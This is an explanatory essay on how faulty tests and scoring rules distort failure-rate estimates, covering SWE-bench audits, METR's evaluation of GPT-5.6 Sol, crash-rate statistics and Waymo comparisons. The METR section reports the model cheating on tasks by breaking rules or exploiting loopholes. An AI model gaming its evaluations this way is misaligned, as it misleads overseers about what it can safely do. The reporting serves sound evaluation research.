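The best-documented evidence about faulty test suites comes from coding benchmarks. These are not safety-critical, although OpenAI writes that such results inform its decisions about safety and deployment. They are useful here because ordinary descriptions define the tasks, programs grade the answers, and several groups have rechecked the grades.

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a real bug report in an open-source project. A model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. The tests come from the fix that the project's programmers wrote. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

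The review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 82 problems (59.4 percent). That is about 16 percent of the full 500, even if the other 362 problems have no faults.

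In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that the description did not. For example, the tests for a repair to the program Pylint imported a function named "get_annotation". The fault report never mentioned that name, so a working repair that used a different one failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. One problem described a single fault in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three faults.

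These faults make the measured failure rate very uncertain. OpenAI gives 80.9 percent as the best score at the time, or about 96 failures in 500 problems. If the model with that score failed all 82 faulty problems, it failed only 14 of the other 418, or 3 percent. If it somehow passed all 82, it failed 96 of the 418, or 23 percent. Without the results for each problem, we can't tell where in that range its failure rate on sound problems lies.

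Models pass some of the faulty problems. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, yet the model mentioned both the parameter and the software version that introduced it in its written reasoning. It had apparently seen the project's release notes during training. A faulty test can therefore favour a model that remembers the original repair over one that solves the problem as described.

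OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgment, counting 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and by their review 249 were broken. "Broken" is itself loosely specified, and the two reviews put the share of broken public tasks at 27.4 and 34.1 percent.

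The best models pass 80.3 percent of these tasks. If 30 percent are broken, only 70 percent are sound, so at least 10 percent of all tasks must be both broken and passed. Some of these may have tests that are too lenient. The engineers named tests that accept incomplete repairs as the most common fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, while the review with AI agents found this fault in 4.1 percent. In other cases, a model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

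Tests can also require the wrong answer. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from the software project Flipt. An operator meant to check that a value was absent from a list instead checked that it was present. The project later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark kept the old tests, so a correct solution fails.

An audit of only failed tasks will find tests that are too strict but miss those that are too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave project maintainers changes that had passed the automatic tests, and reports that they would have rejected many of them. A rejection does not prove that a test was too lenient, because the maintainers may have had reasons other than a fault, such as code that is hard to maintain. METR also included the original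 human repairs, which gives some idea of how strict the maintainers are. It assumed that they would have rejected any change that had failed the tests, but OpenAI's audit, published about two weeks earlier, casts doubt on that assumption.

The company Datacurve estimated how often the tests in SWE-bench Pro accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 randomly chosen tasks and had a language model judge the results. The tests accepted 8.5 percent of the wrong solutions and rejected 24 percent of the correct ones. If that were true of the whole benchmark, a perfect model would score only 76 percent, but models have reached 80.3 percent, so the rates cannot hold for every model and task. An independent check would be useful, because Datacurve also makes a competing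 benchmark and found hardly any such mistakes in it.

### Proving that a test contradicts its task

Audits by engineers are expensive, and they usually come after people have relied on the scores. The tool in *SpecGuard* looks for conflicts between description and tests before any model attempts the task. One AI agent reads the description and the code, without the tests, and writes a formal specification of the intended behaviour. Another translates the tests into formal requirements. A third connects the two, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies whether they contradict each other. The aim is to prove that

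¬∃*f*. Spec(*f*) ∧ Test(*f*)

A contradiction means that no program *f* can satisfy both the specification and the tests. One task in the trial requires years to be written in four digits. The formal specification therefore produces "0001" for year 1, but the researchers had altered a test to expect "001". Lean confirms the contradiction, and anyone can recheck the proof without trusting the AI that wrote it.

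The researchers altered a test in this way in each of the trial's 349 tasks. The table compares the tool, run with two different models, with a simpler method that takes the majority verdict from five readings of each task by GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column shows results for the same tasks with their original tests.

| Method | Conflict found | Wrongly cleared | No verdict | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
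| SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| SpecGuard with Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| Majority verdict of GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the simple verdict found slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard did. It also classified all the other tasks as sound, whereas SpecGuard usually gave no verdict when it found no conflict. A user who held back every task without a clean verdict would catch about 92 percent of the conflicts but also hold back about 24 percent of the unaltered tasks.

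SpecGuard had a formal proof for 51.1 percent of the altered tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, and for slightly fewer with the other models. These proofs are reliable only if the task was translated faithfully. An expert checked 60 proven conflicts and found that 52 represented the task faithfully and 6 did not. One proof would have succeeded regardless of what the test required, because the connecting code did not use the test's requirements, so its verdict was correct only by luck.

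Vague descriptions limit the tool too. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour the description did not mention, so the proper result was no verdict. GPT-5.6 Sol still produced a proof in 32 percent of runs on these tasks. The researchers counted these proofs as successes because they knew they had altered the test, but the model must have drawn on something other than the description, perhaps the existing code. SpecGuard found nine of 22 real conflicts from public software projects, wrongly cleared one and gave no verdict on twelve.

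The definition of a conflict also leaves out most of the faults that OpenAI found. A program that repairs Pylint and happens to name its function "get_annotation" satisfies both the description and the tests, so there is no contradiction to prove, even though the test is unfair. The same is true of tests that demand extra behaviour. SpecGuard suits cases like the Flipt operator, where the test requires the opposite of what the description asks for.

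### One model and three results

A test suite can have sound tests and still give no usable figure if its designers have not settled what counts as success. METR (2026) had this problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June on its suite of software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR summarises such results as a 50 percent time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

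METR detected more cheating, meaning breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it, by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, according to Research & Development World. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, so the scoring rule alone changed the result by a factor of about 24. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

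Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four properly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 57 percent (four of seven) if the testers discard those attempts. Counting cheating as failure puts the 50 percent time horizon below 16 hours, while the other two rules put it above. If cheating is common on the longest tasks, the choice of rule determines how far the estimate extends beyond the task lengths that the suite can measure well.

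Discarding the doubtful attempts also relies on an assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. If a model cheats mostly on tasks it could not have solved honestly, discarding those attempts removes failures and makes the model look better. Here it also removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which is much of the reason the interval is so wide.

The right rule for scoring cheating depends on how the result will be used. A company that wants to know whether it can hand a job to the model should count cheating as failure, because the job was not done as asked. Someone estimating what the model could achieve at its best learns little from an attempt in which it took a shortcut. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The post discloses that OpenAI had to approve it before publication, though its statement that the model cheats more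 than others does not favor OpenAI.

### Cases in which the right answer is "cannot tell"

*BoardSafety*, by Yang and colleagues, contains 298 cases, each with the manufacturer's rule that determines its label. Of these, 41 leave out the quantity needed to judge safety. For example, a question might ask whether a battery is safe for the Due without giving its voltage. The correct answer is that the information is insufficient. This label applies exactly when the facts given allow both a value that obeys the rule and one that breaks it.

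The table shows the percentage of correct answers from six models on three of the suite's six kinds of case. The models received the rules for each board and had to explain their reasoning in four steps.

| Model | Operation breaks a rule | Operation is well within the limits | Decisive information missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 80.5 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.0 | 86.2 | 19.5 |
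| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.1 | 25.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.7 | 55.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70.8 | 51.7 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.4 | 91.4 | 14.6 |

All six models did far better on rule violations (66.4 to 84.1 percent) than on missing information (0 to 19.5 percent). But the high scores for violations are partly misleading. Llama-3.2-3B scored highest on violations but was right about only a quarter of the clearly safe operations, so it seems to call most operations unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get every violation right and score 48.3 percent on the whole suite. Paired cases are harder to pass this way. Gemma-3-12B, the best model overall, got both cases right in only 4 of the 15 pairs with one case on each side of a limit.

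These models are small and well behind the current leaders, so their scores are weak evidence of what better models can do. But they do show that the choice of test cases can hide a failure. Gemma-3-12B answered 69 percent of all cases correctly. Without the 41 cases that lack information, it would have scored 77 percent, and the suite would not have shown that the model usually gives a definite verdict when it has no basis for one.

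A railway could add similar cases, such as images in which a signal box hides the rails and nobody can judge the distance. A detector with only two possible reports would fail all of them. That might persuade the railway to allow a third report, "uncertain", that makes the train slow down. That option helps when a fact is missing, but it doesn't resolve a dispute over what "near" means.

### Auditing a suite

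Someone who inherits the railway's 10,000 labelled scenes could check them as follows.

1. Write down the rule for each label. Yang and colleagues can trace every label to a manufacturer's rule and calculate it again. If no sentence in the specification settles a scene, mark it as disputed.

2. Have people judge scenes without seeing the existing label or the detector's report. OpenAI's engineers formed their own view of each task before they read the automatic analysis. In *BoardSafety*, a language model that labelled 220 cases blind agreed with 209 of the labels, and the review that followed led to repairs in 31 of the underlying rules.

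3. Try to break the scoring in both directions. Construct a correct output that it might reject, such as a box drawn around a person and the bicycle they are pushing, and a wrong one that it might accept, such as a box around the bicycle alone.

4. Check passes as well as failures. The invented detector has 218 recorded errors and 9,782 recorded successes. Suppose reviewers find that 44 of the errors come from wrong labels. An audit that stopped there would reduce the count to 174. If the reviewers also check 500 random successes and find that 5 were really errors, about 98 of the 9,782 are probably errors too, and the estimate becomes 174 + 98 = 272. The audit of failures alone would have moved the error rate in the wrong direction.

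5. Find out whether the developers trained the detector on any of the scenes, or on neighbouring frames from the same recordings. If they did, replace those scenes, because success on them may reflect memory.

6. Compare the mix of scenes with the conditions on the line, and weight the results where the two differ. Keep scenes that testers chose for their difficulty in a separate set with its own score.

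7. Fix the treatment of disputed scenes before looking at the results, then calculate the rate under every other reasonable rule as well. If the verdict on the detector changes with the rule, publish the whole range and return to the specification.

8. Record every correction and give the suite a new version number, then score all the detectors again. Otherwise a detector that somebody tested on the old labels may seem better or worse than a newer one only because the labels changed.

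## How many tests a low failure rate needs

Even a carefully audited test suite is a tiny sample of what a system may meet in service. A small black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels, each either black or white, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible images, or about 10³⁰⁸. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 10²⁹⁰ seconds to check them all, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Most of these images are random speckle that no camera would record, but even if only one in 10²⁰⁰ resembled a real scene, 10¹⁰⁸ would remain.

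Testers therefore have to draw a sample and estimate a probability from it. This may seem odd for a program that always gives the same output for the same input, since it is simply right or wrong on each image. The chance lies in which image comes next. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the error rate of a neural network N as

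error rate = Σ 1[N(*x*) ≠ f(*x*)] × O(*x*), summed over all inputs *x*

Here f(*x*) is the correct answer, O(*x*) is the probability that *x* occurs in service, and the term in square brackets is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. The calculations below assume at first that f exists, although a loosely specified task has no such function.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails each test with probability *p*, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want *n* to be large enough that a system this bad would pass them all at most 5 percent of the time:

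(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The evidence needed at several limits agrees with tables in Ladkin and Littlewood's guidance for engineers, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015).

| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free evidence, 95% confidence | Failure-free evidence, 99% confidence | Time for one system running non-stop (95%) |
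|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands | Depends on how often demands occur |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours | 460,000 hours | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours | 460 million hours | 34,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours | 340,000 years |

Only scenes with a person in them can show how often the train's detector misses people. To show that it misses fewer than one person in 10,000, testers need 30,000 such scenes. If they draw scenes at random and 1 percent contain people, they need to draw 3 million.

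A single failure raises the number of tests required from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, and two failures raise it to 6.3/*p*. Testers also have to decide beforehand how many failures they will allow. If they plan 30,000 tests but extend the run to 47,000 after one failure, a system with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁴ can pass with either no failures in the first 30,000 tests or one in all 47,000. It then passes about 7.7 percent of the time instead of 5.

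### Longer than any test programme

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies tested in parallel would still take an average of 114 years to produce one.

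They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement in the failure rate. For one experimental program, the extrapolated rate met the target only after 23 repairs, and finding the last of those faults would have taken about 340,000 years. The other is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more fail together on about three in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson had tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. A year of testing would also probably miss shared failures that occur once in 100,000 hours.

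Systems that rarely make decisions are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system makes one decision a day and each test lasts a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. They add that someone must also check each answer, which often takes longer than running the program. If each check takes 30 seconds, the wait rises from 1.3 years to about 400 years.

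Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the system, the probability that it survives a further time *t* after running for *t*₀ without failure is

R(*t*) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 hours without one, but only about one chance in a thousand of another million. Repairs bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one example from a command and control system, between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew nearly twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

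They advised designing the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on such extreme reliability. British nuclear guidance at the time did this by not letting anyone assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, a rate that 30,000 tests can support. Aviation took a different approach. Lohn notes that its software standard, DO-178C, warns that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error the way they can for random hardware failures.

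In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the 3/*p* rule to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95 percent confidence that the cars are at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need more than 12 years to drive that far. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) revisit the RAND study in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They report that if some fatalities occur, it takes about 5 billion miles to show that the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers.

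Computers have since made long simulated tests much cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, where they revisit their argument, but write that the doubt then shifts to whether the simulator and the oracle are trustworthy. They also reject the fixed limits of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ that others had attributed to them. What testing can support depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget.

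### Starting from earlier evidence

The RAND calculation does not use anything the developers knew before testing. Its 95 percent confidence means only that a car worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of a clean record. Bayesian inference instead gives the probability that the car meets the limit, by combining the test results with a prior, which describes what the assessor believed beforehand.

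Few assessors can justify a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the car meets its design goal". The method then finds which of the priors that fit this belief gives the least favourable result.

In their worked case, the limit *p* is the human fatality rate, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and the design goal *g* is a rate a hundred times lower. Let *b* be the assessor's prior confidence that the car meets the goal. With no fatalities, the worst prior puts probability *b* on the goal itself and the rest on a rate barely above the limit, because such a car is the hardest unsafe one to expose. After *n* clean miles, the confidence that the car meets the limit is then

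confidence = *b* / [*b* + (1 − *b*) × e^(−*n*(*p* − *g*))]

With *b* at 90 percent, 69 million clean miles, a quarter of the RAND figure, raise the confidence to 95 percent. With *b* at 10 percent, it takes 476 million. With *b* at 95 percent, the formula requires no miles, because the assessor already has the confidence the test was meant to provide.

The saving is therefore only as justified as the choice of *b*. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing *b* on simulation, experience with similar systems, and verification of a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car. But Littlewood and Strigini had shown that a development method's good record is weak evidence. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After eight successes, that probability is 90 percent. Success here would mean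 producing a car a hundred times safer than a human driver, and under the 3/*p* rule each of the eight cars would need 27.5 billion miles without a failure to establish that.

The method also requires many more miles when failures occur. Suppose 43 people died, at a rate consistent with a car 20 percent safer than human drivers. An assessor who began 90 percent confident that the car was a hundred times safer would need 79 billion miles to support the 20 percent claim, 16 times the RAND figure. The requirement is so large because the deaths are strong evidence against the hundredfold goal, and the assessor had specified no belief about rates between that goal and the limit.

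### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling can also reduce the number of tests needed. Testers choose dangerous scenes more often than they occur in service. To correct for this, they weight each result by the scene's probability in service divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose one in 1,000 people near the railway is in dark fog, and the detector misses 10 percent of the people in dark fog and nobody else. Its true miss rate is 10⁻⁴. A random sample of 10,000 people contains about ten in dark fog and produces one miss on average, and often none. If testers instead make half of the 10,000 scenes dark fog, they see about 500 misses. Each miss has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁴, which matches the true rate. The estimate's standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is about 4 percent of the rate. Random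 sampling would need some 5 million scenes to be as precise.

The estimate is accurate only if the weights are. If dark fog is really three times as common as the testers assumed, the miss rate is three times as high as they estimated. The low standard error also depends on the detector never missing anyone in ordinary conditions. Finding no misses in 5,000 ordinary scenes shows only that the miss rate there is below 3 / 5,000, or 6 × 10⁻⁴, which is six times the rate the testers were trying to measure. A single miss in those scenes would have a weight of nearly 2 and would triple the estimate.

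Importance sampling saves the most tests when testers already know where the failures are. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that such accelerated methods typically require a validated simulation, detailed failure records or a complete prior. A railway can obtain fog statistics, but it has no comparable source of data on how people behave near a track.

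### What the calculation takes for granted

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their guidance partly because developers would "put in the numbers" from their operating records and claim that their software had reached a certain safety level. They say this generally won't work, because the records rarely meet the conditions that the mathematics requires. If those conditions hold, 30,000 tests without a failure should support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The table shows what happens to that claim when one condition isn't met.

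| Assumption | An example of how it fails | Limit that the tests then support |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are independent | Failures come in runs of ten on average | 1 in 1,000 |
| Inputs occur as often as in use | 5 percent of people in service are in heavy rain, and none in the test | About 1 in 20 |
| The system does not change | Developers retrain the detector afterwards | None, without evidence about the change |
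| Testers recognise every failure | They recognise only half | 2 in 10,000 |

Testing on video can easily break the first assumption. If 30,000 images show 3,000 people in ten frames each, and the detector either finds a person in all ten frames or misses them in all ten, the testers have run only 3,000 tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes such dependence with an extra unknown, *r*, the probability that a test fails when the one before it failed. The 3/*p* rule then becomes roughly 3 / [*p* × (1 − *r*)]. If *r* is 0.9, showing that the failure rate is below a given limit takes ten times as many tests.

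Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in the test must follow exactly the same pattern as the inputs in use. They describe software that stops performing its normal function when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The operating records don't contain that combination. A new customer whose equipment occasionally produces it will see regular failures, even though the inputs otherwise match the records. Conditions that nobody thought to record can also matter. In another of their examples, a program's developers assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it failed soon after the assessors switched on a jammer.

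Sources differ on how much old test evidence still applies after a system changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. Zhao and colleagues give some credit for tests of the old version. Suppose the old version of a car has driven the 69 million clean miles from the worked case. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 percent confident of this, it needs 19 million more, and at 80 percent it needs 170 million more. The last figure is higher than the old version needed because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to believe that the new version meets the design goal.

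The fourth assumption depends on the oracle. If testers recognise a share *s* of failures, *n* tests with no recorded failures limit only the rate of recognised failures, *s* × *p*. The limit on *p* is 3 / (*s* × *n*), so it doubles if testers recognise only half of the failures. False alarms by the oracle make even a perfect system seem to fail.

Some failures are hard to recognise even with complete records. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can make an automated vehicle brake. If the vehicle brakes and no accident follows, braking may still have been unnecessary. To find out, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on the model they use. Records may also not distinguish needless braking from a failure to brake. Salako and Muhammad find that even cautious use of such records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. They still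 assume that each recorded failure really was one, and don't model uncertainty about the labels.

Two critics have called this approach to evaluating software flawed. Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that their examples do not meet the conditions the mathematics requires. This defends the mathematics but does not establish how often real software meets those conditions. A learned detector that works on video in changing weather, with regular retraining and human labels, is unlikely to meet them.

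### The score and the wider claim

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy, as the consultant Gleb Tsipursky explains in an article for engineers. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of test items. Generalised accuracy is an estimate of performance across a broader population of similar tasks, and it depends on assumptions about what that population is and how the test items relate to it.

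Suppose a language model attempts 500 tasks and solves 450, for a benchmark accuracy of 90 percent. If its answers vary between runs, running the same tasks ten times will give a more precise average for those 500, but the 5,000 results are not 5,000 independent samples of the work the model will do in service. If the tasks are a random sample of that work, a single run supports a generalised accuracy of 90 percent, give or take about 2.6 percentage points. If somebody chose the tasks because they were easy to grade, that choice adds an error of unknown size, which the 2.6-point margin does not include.

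A developer can use benchmark accuracy to find out which of two models did better on the benchmark's tasks. But a safety claim is always about generalised accuracy, because the train will encounter scenes that are not in the test suite.

### More tests do not settle disputes

The better of the two invented train detectors, with 20 clear errors and 300 disputed scenes in 10,000, had an error rate between 0.2 and 3.2 percent. The 0.2 percent also has a sampling error, because another 10,000 scenes might have produced 14 clear errors or 27. For 95 percent confidence, the margin is

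1.96 × √(0.002 × 0.998 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0009, or 0.09 percentage points

The table shows both uncertainties as the test grows, if the detector and the mix of scenes stay the same.

| Scenes tested | Sampling error on the rate of clear errors | Width of the interval from disputed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±0.09 points | 3 points |
| 100,000 | ±0.03 points | 3 points |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.009 points | 3 points |

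At 10,000 scenes, the interval from the disputes is about 17 times as wide as the one from sampling, and at a million it is about 170 times as wide. A larger test gives a more precise estimate of the share of disputed scenes but does not reduce that share. After the first 10,000 scenes, the railway would learn more by spending its money on a clearer specification, or on surveying where people actually stood, than on more images.

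Bensalem and colleagues count this kind of disagreement as part of the Bayes error, the error that remains even for the best possible classifier. It is above zero when two people label the same image differently. No amount of training removes it, though better data preparation can reduce it.

Disputes also affect the 3/*p* rule, which applies only if every test is marked as a pass or a failure. Suppose a detector makes no clear error in 30,000 scenes, but labellers disagree about 900 of them. If testers count the disputed scenes as passes, they can claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If they count them as failures, the measured rate is 3 percent, 300 times that limit. If they discard them, the remaining 29,100 tests support a limit of 1.03 in 10,000, but only for scenes on which labellers agree. The train will also encounter scenes on which they disagree.

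## Counting harm in operation

The railway could avoid many of these disputes by counting collisions instead of classifying the detector's outputs. Labellers may argue about whether a man was "near" the track, but hardly anyone will dispute that a train hit him. There is also no need to decide, as there was in the Uber crash, whether perception or planning made the error. The count measures hazardous failures of the whole system, including the brakes, fences and staff as well as the detector.

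To turn a count into a useful rate, the railway first chooses an outcome, such as a collision that injures someone. It then measures the exposure, which is the amount of operation in which that outcome could have occurred, for example in kilometres travelled. It also needs a comparison, such as trains with human drivers, and must adjust for differences in conditions between the two.

Adjusting for where trains run can determine the result. Suppose trains with drivers hit 2 people per million kilometres on open lines and 0.2 on fenced ones, and run the same distance on each, for an overall rate of 1.1. Automatic trains have the same two rates but do 90 percent of their running on fenced lines. Their overall rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.38, so they seem 65 percent safer although they are no safer on either kind of line. A fair benchmark weights the drivers' rates by the share of running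 that automatic trains do on each kind of line.

### Waymo's crashes and those of human drivers

The driverless taxi company Waymo publishes a comparison of this kind. By June 2026 it covered 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's crash data comes from reports that it must file with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, and includes only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo then weights this benchmark towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

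| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Each outcome includes anyone hurt in the crash, inside or outside the Waymo, whoever was at fault. The company also reports how many fewer crashes it had than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Those figures imply about 183 injury crashes, where the human benchmark predicts 1,024, and 3 serious ones, where it predicts 58.

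Waymo calculates the uncertainty of its rates with the exact Poisson method, which is standard for counts of rare events. For 183 crashes, the 95 percent interval runs from 157 to 212, which gives a reduction of 79 to 85 percent if the benchmark is exact. For the 3 serious crashes, the interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which gives a reduction of 85 to 99 percent on the same assumption. The count of serious crashes could still rise, because Waymo takes severity from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" when it cannot get the report in time. Two more would lower the reduction from 95 to 91 percent.

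Earlier studies by Waymo's researchers, which were peer-reviewed, found similar reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that they found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury over 7.1 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85 percent reduction in suspected serious injuries over 56.7 million miles.

Comparing crash rates can mislead if one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company that counts each of its own vehicles in a crash has to compare its rate with the figure for vehicles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would seem to crash about 1.8 times as often as they do if its rate were compared with the figure for crashes.

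### What counts as a crash

Not every collision causes an injury, and most are minor. In 41 percent of the crashes that Waymo reported to the regulator, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. Waymo gives no figure for human drivers in such minor collisions, because nobody can estimate one with much certainty.

Since 2014, California has required companies that test driverless cars to report any property damage, whereas human drivers typically report a crash to the police only if the damage exceeds $1,000, according to the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). An order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in force since 2021, also covers minor damage. Comparing all reported contacts would therefore set a nearly complete record for driverless cars against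 a very incomplete one for human drivers. In its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) counted only two collisions that people would typically have reported to the police.

The result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers count. In the study of 7.1 million miles, the reduction was 55 percent for police-recorded crashes and 80 percent for crashes with an injury, with the same cars and miles in both comparisons.

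In its own 2026 analysis, IIHS counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Safe Home Alabama (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. Streetsblog NYC (2026) gives the reductions by city as 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of these three cities, at 90 percent, and Los Angeles the smallest, at 65 percent. Streetsblog suggests that San Francisco's low figure may come from inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. What a person would typically report is itself loosely specified, so someone has to judge whether each Waymo collision qualifies.

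Crashes that human drivers never report make the benchmark too low. For the injury comparison, Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, and so divides the recorded number by 0.68. Without that correction, the benchmark of 3.77 would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. If half of all injury crashes went unreported, the reduction would be 87 percent. Waymo's injury crash rate is clearly lower than the benchmark under any of these assumptions, but the choice of assumption changes the result more than chance error does.

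The correction for underreporting is larger and less certain for minor crashes. Waymo's page cites the same federal study for two different estimates of the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported, 60 percent in one place and 69.7 percent in another. The first would multiply the recorded number by 2.5 and the second by 3.3. Waymo makes no correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage in those categories.

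### Which drivers, and whose crash

The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and speeding drivers. It reflects the traffic that Waymo's cars would replace, but Streetsblog considers it far too low a bar. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injury than the general driving population. Against a somewhat stricter benchmark, people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

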